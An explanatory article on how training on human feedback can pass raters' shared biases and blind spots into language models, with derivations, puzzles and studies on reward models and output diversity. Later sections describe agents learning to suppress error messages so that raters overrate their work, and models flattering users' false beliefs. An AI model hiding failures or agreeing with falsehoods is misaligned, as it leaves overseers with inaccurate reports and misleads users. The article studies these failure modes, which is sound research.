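# How training on human feedback can make AI models copy human biases and blind spots

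## Human feedback and the answers people get wrong

Human feedback, in machine learning, means judgements by people that developers use to train a model. These people, called raters, label data or choose between answers that a model has written. Nearly all the large language models behind today's chatbots have had some training of this kind, because nobody has a formula for qualities such as helpfulness, but people can usually recognise a helpful answer. The method depends on raters being right, or at least on their errors cancelling out. When most people share an error, raters tend to choose the wrong answer over the correct one, and training on their choices can push a model towards the mistake.

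One example is the checker-shadow illusion, a picture by the vision scientist Edward Adelson (1995). A cylinder stands on a checkerboard and casts a shadow over part of it. One square in full light is labelled A, and one in the shadow is labelled B. A looks dark grey and B looks pale, but they are exactly the same shade on the page or screen. Bach's interactive copy, *Adelson's Checker-shadow illusion*, has a cover that hides everything around the two squares. With the cover in place, they look the same.

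Suppose a rater sees the original picture with the question "Are A and B the same shade of grey?" and two answers from a model, one that they are the same and one that A is plainly darker. A looks darker to the rater, who picks the false answer. The rater wasn't careless, but the training data now records the correct answer as the worse one.

### From pretraining to RLHF

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage. People wrote most of the text it learned from, so that text includes common human mistakes and often their corrections.

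The simplest feedback human raters give is a label, such as "dog" for a photograph or "abusive" for a reply. A model trained on such labels learns to give the label that raters would give, which for most photographs is also the correct one.

Instruction tuning is further training on example requests and good responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI tuned GPT-3, a base model, to imitate responses written by raters. Comparing answers is quicker than writing good ones, so raters also ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. A ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six comparisons. Records of which answer a rater chose are called preference data.

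Developers use preference data to train a reward model, which scores answers as raters would. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on software for this kind of training, describes the classic way to build one. Developers take the language model after its first tuning, remove the final layer that turns its internal state into words, and train what remains to output a single score for a request and a response.

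Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses that number to train the language model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting behaviour, since it could otherwise drift into odd text that happens to score well. The reward model replaces the raters in this loop and scores answers to requests they may never have seen, so a mistaken pattern in a few thousand comparisons could in principle affect a great many answers.

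Some feedback can come from AI models or automatic checks instead of people. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a variant in which an AI model gives feedback based on principles that developers set in advance. Much current training also uses verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as a test suite. Neither method removes the problem entirely, because the judging model has also learned from people and many questions have no automatic check.

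### How raters go wrong

The rater in the checker-shadow case has a perceptual bias, a regular error in how people see or hear something. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes visual illusions as a mismatch between a stimulus's physical properties and how people perceive it. In the famous Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with arrowheads pointing inward at its ends looks longer than an equally long line with arrowheads pointing outward.

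Such effects are by-products of something useful. Adelson's explanation of the checker shadow, on the site of the Perceptual Science Group @ MIT, is that people need to know the colour of surfaces, but can't judge it well from the light that reaches the eye alone. A white surface in shadow can reflect less light than a black one in full light. The visual system therefore compares each square with its neighbours and largely ignores gradual changes in brightness, which tend to come from shadows. B is lighter than the squares around it and lies in a soft-edged shadow, so it looks like a light square. The squares still look different even to people who know this.

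A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgement or reasoning, and the best-known demonstration is probably the Linda problem. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, and as a student she cared about social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second option.

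That answer cannot be right, whatever Linda is like. Imagine 200 women who fit the description, and suppose that 10 of them are bank tellers and that 8 of those 10 are active feminists. The chance that Linda is a bank teller is then 10/200, or 5%, and the chance that she is both is 8/200, or 4%. In general,

P(teller and feminist) = P(teller) × P(feminist, given teller) = 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04

and since the last factor can never exceed 1, the product can never exceed P(teller). Even if all ten tellers were feminists, the two options would only tie.

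Tversky and Kahneman tried to eliminate the error. Students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, so the researchers had another group rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, where that reading makes little sense. Even then, 82% gave the feminist bank teller the higher score. When the researchers reworded the plain option to "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still made the error. It was less common among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% of whom made it on the rating scale. But practising internists who ranked a patient's likely symptoms made the same kind of mistake in 91% of cases on average.

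In one variant of the Linda problem, which closely resembles a rater's task, the experimenters showed 58 students two arguments and asked which was more convincing. The first was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so "bank teller" must be more likely. The second was that Linda resembles an active feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. The second argument is invalid, but 65% of the students chose it. If the two arguments were answers from a model, this would be a preference comparison in which the valid answer lost. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses the Linda problem in this way as its opening example of how cognitive bias can enter RLHF.

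Base rates cause similar trouble. The base rate of a disease is the share of people who have it, before anyone looks at a test result. In the standard problem a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%, and the question is how likely a person with a positive result is to have the disease. Take 1,000 people. One of them is ill, and the test finds that case (the problem does not actually guarantee this, but the usual solution assumes it). Of the 999 healthy people, 5%, or about 50, test positive as well. So there are about 51 positive results and one sick person. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same figure:

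P(ill, given positive) = (1 × 0.001) / (1 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.02

The answer is 2%. Researchers at Harvard Medical School asked 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students this question, and only 14 got it right, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* (2014). The most common answer was 95%. So a rater with medical training could well mark down a model for giving the correct figure.

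Psychologists disagree about whether such errors come from a general weakness in human reasoning about chance or from the way the problems present their information (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021, *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*). There is good evidence for the second view. People who imagine 200 women like Linda tend to see that the bank tellers must outnumber the feminist bank tellers, and in one experiment, asking for probability estimates instead of a ranking cut the error rate from 78% to 42%. On base-rate problems, a meta-analysis found about 4% correct answers when the numbers were given as probabilities and about 24% when they were given as counts of people, such as "80 out of 100 women". Even with counts, about 76% answered incorrectly, and *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* points out that this group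 included medical professionals. Raters' error rate on a topic therefore probably depends on how the competing answers are phrased, so no single laboratory error rate can be applied to feedback in general.

In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks a door, say door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat, then offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining closed door. Switching wins 2/3 of the time and staying wins 1/3, because the car is equally likely to be behind each door. If it is behind door 1, staying wins. If it is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3, and if it is behind door 3, the host has to open door 2, so switching wins in both cases. Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues (2018), in *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma*, report that between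 79% and 87% of people across several cultures stay with their door, and that most think the odds are equal either way.

Mueser and Granberg (1999), in *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited*, show that the 2/3 chance of winning by switching depends on the host always opening a losing door and always offering the switch, a rule that many versions of the puzzle leave out. The host must also choose at random when both unpicked doors hide goats. If the host made the offer only to contestants who had already picked the car, switching would always lose. So a rater who rejects "switch" may be making the usual mistake or, less often, may have noticed that the question is incomplete. Mathematical training doesn't always prevent the mistake, since the mathematician Paul Erdős reportedly resisted the standard answer even after seeing a computer simulation of it.

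In all these cases the rater has the relevant facts and misreads them. A blind spot, by contrast, is something raters fail to notice or cannot observe when they judge an answer. Someone who compares two summaries of a long contract without the contract at hand cannot tell that the smoother summary drops a clause. Someone with two minutes per comparison will not run the code in both answers. Horter and colleagues cite two relevant known problems of RLHF: people make simple mistakes because they lack time, attention or care, and a model's output can mislead them. Blind spots may well be the most common source of bad feedback, though the puzzles have the advantage of a known right answer and decades of data on human error.

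### Noise and systematic error

Adding raters reduces the effect of occasional, unrelated mistakes, but it makes the wrong answer look more certain when most raters choose it. Suppose each rater has a 20% chance of choosing the wrong answer, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority of three raters is then wrong about 10% of the time, and the majority of nine about 2%. If instead 85% of raters choose wrongly, as the students did on the Linda problem, the majority of three is wrong about 94% of the time, and the majority of nine about 99.4%.

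The 20% case is random noise, but the 85% case is systematic error, which most raters make in the same direction. Horter and colleagues point out that the usual mathematical model of raters treats every departure from their true preferences as uniform noise. Agreement between raters, a common check on data quality, doesn't reveal systematic error either, because raters who share an illusion agree closely with each other.

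### When a model should disagree with people

A correct divergence is a model answer that is right but differs from what most people would say, such as "A and B are the same shade" or "2%". Whether an answer qualifies depends closely on the question. For the Müller-Lyer figure, the correct answer to "Which line is longer?" is "neither", but the correct answer to "Which line looks longer?" is the line with the reversed arrowheads. A model that answered "neither" to the second question would be wrong about human vision. The checker shadow question can also be read as asking about the board in the scene rather than the grey on the screen, in which case B really is a light square in shadow and A is a dark one.

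The usual answer to the Linda problem also fits a different question. When another set of students was asked how closely Linda resembles the typical member of each group, 85% ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller, and Tversky and Kahneman did not object to this ranking. The mistake is to answer about resemblance when the question is about probability. After conceding the point, one of their participants explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." A rater told to pick the better answer could reasonably say the same.

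These errors harm real models only if the feedback that developers collect contains them and training on that feedback passes them on. The experiments tested students and physicians, not raters, on puzzles that psychologists had designed to produce mistakes, whereas raters mostly judge ordinary requests and can sometimes look things up. Horter and colleagues hold that training does pass the errors on, but they also note that models pick up human biases during pretraining. A model may therefore fail the Linda problem because of its pretraining text, or solve it only by repeating a solution that textbooks have printed for decades. To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers have to compare the same model before and after it trains on feedback, using problems that it cannot have memorised.

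## How a shared human error becomes the training target

A short derivation shows how RLHF should change a model when most raters share an error. The derivation assumes unlimited comparisons and training that reaches the best possible result, so it predicts the direction of the effect more reliably than its size in any real system.

### What the reward model learns

Let r(A) be the true quality of answer A, the score that a fully informed judge would give it. Let b(A) be a shared bias: whatever draws raters in general towards the answer, or puts them off it, for reasons unrelated to quality. A visual illusion can cause such a bias, and so can a wrong intuition about probability, or typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar text when quality is equal. Raters choose by the sum of the two:

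u(A) = r(A) + b(A)

The Bradley-Terry model, the standard formula for paired comparisons, converts these scores into the probability that a rater prefers A to B:

P(A over B) = logistic(u(A) − u(B)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. An answer that leads by 1 point wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by 3 points wins about 95%. Many papers multiply the lead by a rationality parameter, β, which represents how reliably raters choose the answer with the higher reward; here β is 1.

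Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its scores until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible. Take one question with a wrong answer and a correct one, and let p be the share of raters who choose the wrong one. If the reward model currently scores the wrong answer d points above the correct one, it predicts that the wrong answer will win with probability logistic(d). Training moves d, on average, in proportion to p − logistic(d), the difference between the raters' actual choices and the prediction. It settles when logistic(d) = p, which means

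d = ln(p / (1 − p))

If 75% of raters choose the wrong answer, d is ln 3, or about 1.1. This equals u(wrong) − u(correct), so the true quality r affects d only through u. The correct answer might be 1 point better in true quality, with raters biased against it by 2.1 points. Unbiased raters would make the same choices if the answer most of them chose were truly 1.1 points better. A developer can't tell from the preference data which of these happened.

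More data only makes the wrong estimate more precise. With 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 0.65 to 1.55. With 10,000, it runs from about 1.05 to 1.14, so the correct answer no longer has any real chance of coming out ahead by luck. Majority voting makes a shared error look more certain, as in the Linda example, so it also widens the learned gap, with d rising from 1.1 to 1.7 when three raters judge each comparison.

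A bias can also enter the reward when it affects only some labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through this case for raters under strain, who may come to prefer emotionally validating answers after long exposure to distressing material. If a fraction f of the labels shifts by an amount δ, the overall preference shifts by f × δ. With 20% of labels shifting by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the score gap changes by 0.12. The paper has no data from raters and offers the strain mechanism as a hypothesis, but the arithmetic holds for any shared bias.

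Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also distinguish bias from correlation. Raters who work for the same company under the same conditions may make similar judgements, and in one of their examples 1,000 such raters provide only as much information as 48 independent ones. Correlation makes the 53% less certain but doesn't raise or lower it. Independent raters would also arrive at 53%, just as people who look at the checker shadow in separate rooms all report that A is darker.

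### From scores to answers

The penalty that holds the language model near its starting behaviour is λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its answer probabilities have moved. The trade-off between this penalty and the average reward has an exact best solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, take as the starting point of their analysis:

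new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(u / λ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1. For two answers, the scaling cancels out:

new odds of wrong against correct = starting odds × exp(d / λ)

If a model starts out giving the correct answer 80% of the time, its odds of giving the wrong answer are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. With d = ln 3 and λ = 1, training multiplies these odds by 3 to 0.75, so the model now gives the wrong answer 0.75/1.75 ≈ 43% of the time. At λ = 0.5 the multiplier is 3² = 9, and at λ = 0.25 it is 3⁴ = 81. The wrong answer becomes more likely than the correct one once λ falls below about 0.79.

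Random errors, by contrast, shrink the learned gap between two answers but can't reverse its sign unless they occur in more than 50% of comparisons. If raters always recognise the correct answer but click the wrong button in 25% of comparisons, the correct answer wins 75% of the time. The learned gap is again ln 3, this time in favour of the correct answer, though it would be much larger without the slips. In general, if raters would choose an answer with probability p and then slip with probability ε, they record it with probability ε + p(1 − 2ε), which stays on the same side of one half as p for any ε below 50%.

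How often the model gives the wrong answer after training, starting from 20%:

| Penalty strength λ | Shared error: 75% of raters choose wrongly | Shared error, majority of three raters | Random error: 25% of choices are slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 57% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 88% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 95% | 99.5% | 0.3% |

A weaker penalty helps when the raters' errors are random but hurts when the errors are shared. Developers who tune λ on ordinary questions, where raters are mostly right, could therefore see steady improvement while the model gets worse on the few questions that fool people. The values of λ in the table don't correspond to settings in any real system, because λ's effect depends on the scale of the rewards.

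The outcome also depends on the model's starting point. If the model begins 99% correct instead of 80%, the same shared error produces wrong answers only 3% of the time at λ = 1 and 8% at λ = 0.5, but still 45% at λ = 0.25. Shapira and colleagues prove a general version: for a given λ, the change depends on the starting probability of the bad behaviour multiplied by the starting probability of its absence, and this product is close to zero when the model is nearly certain. Knowing a subject well from pretraining therefore gives a model some protection against raters who get it wrong.

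Shapira and colleagues also tested the amplification step on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They added a mistaken suggestion from the user to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Next, they had a language model write N answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, a simple substitute for RLHF in which a larger N means stronger pressure towards high scores. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the others.

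This is good evidence that optimisation magnifies any tilt in the reward model, but weaker evidence about where the tilt comes from. Raters may like a supportive tone even when they know the user is wrong, or they may share the user's false belief. Only the second possibility is a shared error about the facts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if it matters much, sycophancy should be worse when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, but they didn't test this. They also warn against simply counting wins instead of averaging the log-odds over pairs of answers, because a few corrections that raters overwhelmingly prefer can outweigh many pairs in which they mildly prefer agreement.

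### Correct answers or approved ones

The algebra above treats one question at a time and assumes plenty of ratings for it. A real reward model scores answers to questions that no rater has seen, so it has to generalize from the comparisons it trained on. It might give high scores to answers that are correct (truth-tracking) or to answers that people would approve of (approval-tracking). A truth-tracking reward model would give a high score to "A and B are the same shade" even though most raters would reject it.

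A reward model that tracks truth and one that tracks approval give the same scores on most questions, because raters usually approve of correct answers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comparisons involve an error that 75% of raters make. The truth-tracking model matches the raters' choice in about 25 of those 100, and the approval-tracking model in about 75. If they perform equally well on everything else, their overall accuracy differs by 50 in 10,000, or half a percentage point. A developer who checks the models against held-out ratings would hardly notice the difference, and would prefer the approval-tracking model if they did. If the data contain no such questions, the ratings cannot distinguish the two models, and how a reward model handles a shared error depends on its pretraining and on which patterns it learns most easily in training.

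Where the data distinguish raters' approval from good outcomes, they favour approval, because the labels record what raters chose. An online dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, applies this reasoning to the goals of an AI system trained on ratings. One participant argues that whenever high ratings and good outcomes differ during training, pursuing ratings earns more reward, so training should favour it. The other replies that a system early in training has no detailed model of the rating process, so simpler lessons, such as "don't hurt people", might be learned first and persist. Neither argument settles the matter, and whether a system has such goals is a harder question than what a reward model predicts. The first argument is stronger for a reward model, because it is trained only to predict raters' choices.

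The reply about simplicity also applies here, but simplicity doesn't always favour the truth. On a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?", a model trained on a lot of text can easily recognise the right answer, but it needs extra knowledge about people to predict how often raters will fall for "Sydney". The reverse may be true of the disease-test problem, where the popular answer takes one subtraction (100% minus the false positive rate) and the correct one takes Bayes' theorem. So approval may be easier to learn than truth on just the questions where the difference matters most. A reward model can also mix the two, following the facts on some topics and popular opinion on others. The models that Shapira and colleagues tested seem to do this, since they favoured the correction on most questions and the user's mistake on a large minority.

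### Predictable errors and noisy labels

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that training on human ratings will reproduce the raters' errors. Item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, describes raters' mistakes as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If the mistakes follow a pattern, the best predictor of human ratings also predicts the mistakes.

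A shared human error often follows a short rule, such as "judge a grey patch by contrast with its neighbours" or "ignore how rare the disease is". A few hundred examples might be enough for a model to learn such a rule, which it can then apply to pictures and diseases that appear nowhere in the training data. Random slips follow no rule, so a model can only memorise them, which doesn't help with the next comparison.

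Yudkowsky goes much further and concludes that an AI which perfectly maximised the rewards people give would kill them. This conclusion requires an enormously powerful system whose goal really is to maximise ratings. One participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* points out that item 20 describes what would follow if a system optimised hard for ratings, but does not show that training would produce such a system. The narrower claim, that a model can learn predictable errors, requires neither that power nor that goal.

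Critics of the narrower claim reply that neural networks can learn well from extremely bad labels. They usually cite *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017). In the first experiment, the researchers added 100 randomly labelled copies of each correctly labelled image of a handwritten digit. A network trained on the mixture still recognised over 90% of new digits. Another network exceeded 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with ten random labels for every correct one. If networks can learn from such labels, a modest amount of human bias might seem unlikely to do much harm.

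Random labels do far less damage than one might expect from their number, because they spread evenly over the wrong answers. Rolnick and colleagues therefore tested uneven noise in a second experiment, with 20 noisy labels for every correct one. With evenly spread noise and ten digits, the correct label makes up about 14% of the labels and each wrong one a little under 10%. The researchers gradually made one wrong label as common as the correct one. The network's performance stayed about the same as with even noise until the two were nearly level, and then dropped. The researchers conclude that networks can tolerate uneven noise as long as the correct label remains the most common by at least a small margin.

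The reply to Yudkowsky depends on that condition. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove a matching result for wrong labels that are spread evenly across the other options. With K possible labels and unlimited data, certain networks still reach the best possible accuracy if the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K. At that share, the correct label stops being the most common. For ten digits the limit is 90%. A comparison between two answers has only two possible labels, so the limit is 50%, far below the 85% of students who failed the Linda problem.

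*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained with 25% random labels stayed competitive with one trained on the original labels. With 50% random labels, it still scored 0.757 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models where guessing scores 0.5. It fell to near chance only when all the labels were random. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that reward model accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% of labels randomly swapped. Both experiments corrupted labels at random, so their results support the right-hand column of the table above but have little bearing on the shared-error columns.

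The digit experiments differ from human feedback in two other ways. First, the chance of a wrong label depended on the digit's class but not on the particular image, whereas an illusion causes errors on particular, recognisable inputs. A network could score 90% overall and still be wrong every time on a small group of images whose labels were mostly wrong. Second, a classifier is counted as correct whenever it ranks the correct label first, but RLHF also uses the size of the lead. If 45% of raters choose the wrong answer, the correct answer's reward is higher by only 0.2, and a slightly more fluent wrong answer could score higher.

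So the label-noise reply works for the many questions that most raters get right, but not for correct divergences, where most raters are wrong.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) offers some evidence on the harder case, in which the wrong answer is the usual label. The experimenters used reinforcement learning to train models on 2,048 problems with known answers. For a chosen share of the problems, they sampled 96 responses from the model and replaced the correct answer with the model's most common wrong one. Training then rewarded the model for giving that wrong answer. Alibaba's Qwen models still improved on new problems even when nearly all the training answers were wrong. Meta's Llama models tended to earn high rewards in training but do worse on new problems, apparently because they had fitted the wrong answers.

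The Qwen result shows that a consistently wrong target does not always produce a wrong model, but its relevance to human bias is limited. The wrong answers came from different mistakes on different problems, with no obvious rule connecting them, so the model had little to carry over to new problems. Errors such as ignoring base rates do follow a rule. A closer test would train a model on one human fallacy across many different problems and check whether it starts to commit that fallacy on new ones.

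Critics also point to weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a capable model trains on a weaker model's labels and often becomes more accurate than its teacher. A model might outgrow human raters in the same way. But *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that research on this effect has generally assumed clean data, although in practice both the weak teacher and the data often have systematic biases. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, within its mathematical framework, that training on a biased teacher's labels does not give a consistent estimate of the truth, meaning one that gets arbitrarily close to the truth with enough data. A student can still beat its teacher by averaging out the teacher's random mistakes, while keeping some of the systematic ones.

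### When raters see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who reason sensibly but lack some of the relevant information. For example, someone who rates a chatbot's answer usually hasn't seen the web pages it drew on, and someone who rates a software agent may see only a short log of a long process.

In their model, the rater sees an observation, forms a belief about what probably happened, and works out the average value of the outcome under that belief. This estimate is G_obs, and the true value of what happened is G. Raters choose between outcomes with the Bradley-Terry formula, using G_obs. Standard RLHF assumes that they saw everything, so with unlimited comparisons it learns G_obs and trains the model to maximise it, provided that the same events always produce the same observation. In the earlier notation, G is the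 true quality r, and G_obs − G is the shared bias b.

In a simplified version of their main example, with invented numbers, an agent is asked to install some software. The installation succeeds half the time, and the rater sees only the log. A successful installation is worth 6 to the user, skipping it is worth 0, and a failure with an error message in the log is worth −4. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because it is harder to find and fix. A hidden failure and a skipped installation both leave an empty log. A trusting rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, and so values the outcome at 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6.

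| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with normal logging | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1 | 1 |
| Installs and suppresses errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−6) = 0 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 2.7 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |

Normal logging is best for the user, but RLHF favours suppressing errors. With these numbers, the rater would have to suspect a hidden failure more than two-thirds of the time before normal logging looked better. Majority voting doesn't help, because every rater sees the same empty log. When Lang and colleagues ran simulations with an artificial rater, the agent switched from hiding errors to normal logging at the level of suspicion their theory predicted. This confirms the mathematics, but the setting was far simpler than a real agent's work.

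Their main theorem describes what such failures have in common. It uses two measures of the rater's mistakes. Overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't, and underestimation error is the reverse. Averaged over everything the agent might do and encounter,

apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error

If one agent is best by the rater's estimate, another is truly best, and neither is best by both standards, then the first has a higher apparent value and a lower true value. The left side of the equation is therefore larger for the first agent, so the right side must be larger too. This means the first agent has more overestimation error, less underestimation error, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first pattern deceptive inflation, in which the agent looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more. They call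 the second overjustification, in which the agent corrects an unfairly low opinion of its work but does worse work to do so.

Suppressing the error messages is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 2.7 in the example, compared with zero for normal logging. In an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, co-author Scott Emmons compares overjustification to a child who has to clean the house and keeps carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents, who are watching television, can see the work going on. The parents are better informed, but the cleaning takes longer and they can't watch in peace. Emmons also explains that "deceptive" here implies nothing about what the agent knows or intends. An agent can learn to hide errors by trial and error if doing so happens to earn better ratings.

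The theorem doesn't specify the size of either effect, and it doesn't apply when the same behaviour is best by both standards. It also assumes that raters reason quite rationally about what they can see, which Lang and colleagues regard as optimistic. Even knowing exactly what raters believe when they see each log would not always solve the problem. In their version of the example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The ratings can therefore provide only an average value for the two cases, and collecting more comparisons can't establish how much the user minds the suppression.

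## What raters reward and what they miss

Whether RLHF fails as the derivation predicts depends on how raters choose. None of the studies reported here asked raters to pick between the correct and the intuitive answer to an optical illusion or a probability puzzle. The closest evidence is the experiment in which 65% of students preferred the invalid argument about Linda, but those students weren't producing training data. Research on preference data has mostly studied stylistic biases and errors that raters don't have time to find.

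### A preference for familiar text

Typicality bias is one of the few shared biases that researchers have both written as a formula and measured. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, start from older findings in psychology: people come to like things they have met before, and text that is easy to read strikes them as truer and better. They suggest that raters' choices reflect

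reward = true quality + α × log(starting probability)

The starting probability is how likely a base model is to produce the answer, used as a measure of how typical the text is. The strength of the bias is α. If α is zero, raters ignore typicality, and as α grows, an unusual answer has to be better by a larger margin for raters to prefer it. The last term is the shared bias b from the previous section.

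To estimate α, the researchers needed pairs of answers that differed in typicality but not correctness. They used HelpSteer, a public dataset that rates each response separately for correctness and helpfulness, and found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same request with equal correctness ratings. They measured each response's typicality by its average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to see how well the difference in typicality predicted which response had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. On this fit, a response that is one standard deviation more typical than the other gets the higher helpfulness rating about 59% of the time. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for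 differences in correctness, α fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

They also looked for the effect in four other preference datasets, using 2,500 pairs from each. The preferred response was the more typical one in 54% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. This check is weaker because it doesn't control for correctness and because GPT-4, not people, labelled one of the datasets.

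Equally correct responses can still differ in quality. A response may be unusual because it rambles or is badly organised, and a rater who marks it down for that isn't biased. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, ran into this problem when they tried to build pairs of short stories that differed only in predictability. To get the less predictable story, they raised the randomness of the model's sampling or picked the least predictable of its ordinary stories. They then read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable one in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic, such as a clock that is a neon display in one sentence and a metal ball in the next. Eight pairs and two readers are too few to settle much, but some of the α in HelpSteer could well reflect a reasonable dislike of muddled text.

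The correctness ratings also limit what we can learn from α about correct divergences. If raters wrongly think 2% is a bad answer to the disease-test problem, they give it a low correctness rating, and the pair drops out of the matched set. So α measures raters' preference between answers they consider equally correct, and excludes the additional effect of their mistakes about correctness.

### From a mild preference to a narrow model

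RLHF's best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / λ). With typicality in the reward, part of that exponential turns back into a power of the starting probability:

exp(α × log(starting probability) / λ) = (starting probability)^(α/λ)

Multiplying this by the starting probability itself adds 1 to the exponent, so

new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/λ) × exp(true quality / λ)

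The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so it cancels, leaving the starting distribution raised to the power 1 + α/λ.

Suppose a model has two equally good answers to a question and gives one 60% of the time and the other 40%. With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the exponent is 6. The starting odds of 1.5 become 1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4, a split of about 92 to 8. At λ = 1, the exponent is 1.5 and the split is about 65 to 35. The effect is larger with many options. If a model tells one joke 20% of the time and eight others 10% of the time each, an exponent of 6 raises the first joke's share to 89%. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain mode collapse, the tendency of trained models to repeat a few stock answers.

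Typicality bias puts correct but unusual answers at a disadvantage. If the popular wrong answer is four times as likely as the correct one under the base model, and α = 0.5, the correct answer starts 0.5 × ln 4 ≈ 0.7 points behind. If raters can see that the correct answer is 1 point better, it wins 58% of comparisons, compared with 73% without the bias. If they can't see any difference in quality, the popular answer wins two-thirds of the time. A typicality bias of this size therefore weakens good feedback on unusual answers and reverses it mainly where raters can't tell which answer is right.

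These examples fit very short answers best. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the training formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The two are the same for a one-token answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. At λ = 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06 instead of 6.7, and a 60/40 split would become roughly 61/39. The direction of the effect is the same either way, but putting the measured α directly into the formula won't predict how much a chatbot's long answers will narrow.

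### How much of the narrowing comes from raters

Trained models give less varied answers than their base models, but much of that change can happen before training on preference data begins. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. For each of 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, they generated 16 answers to each request across 15 tasks and measured how much those 16 differed in meaning.

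In the version built for step-by-step reasoning, instruction tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity. The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on preference data without a separate reward model. It removed only another 4%. In the general-purpose version, instruction tuning removed 38% and DPO removed 23%. Models that skipped both stages and trained only on rewards such as automatic checks kept 93% of the base model's diversity.

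The reasoning version's instruction tuning used answers from just two other AI models, and Karouzos and colleagues think this explains the steep early drop. No rater chose between those answers. A GPT model judged some of the general-purpose version's preference pairs. So Olmo 3 shows that a model can narrow severely without typicality bias in human raters, but we can learn little from it about how strong that bias is where developers do rely on human raters.

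Some of the lost diversity was in wrong answers. On a set of Python programming tasks, only 38% of the drop in diversity remained when the researchers compared correct answers alone, and the rest came from the model giving fewer wrong ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained. A loss of diversity is therefore poor evidence of bias unless researchers separate right answers from wrong ones.

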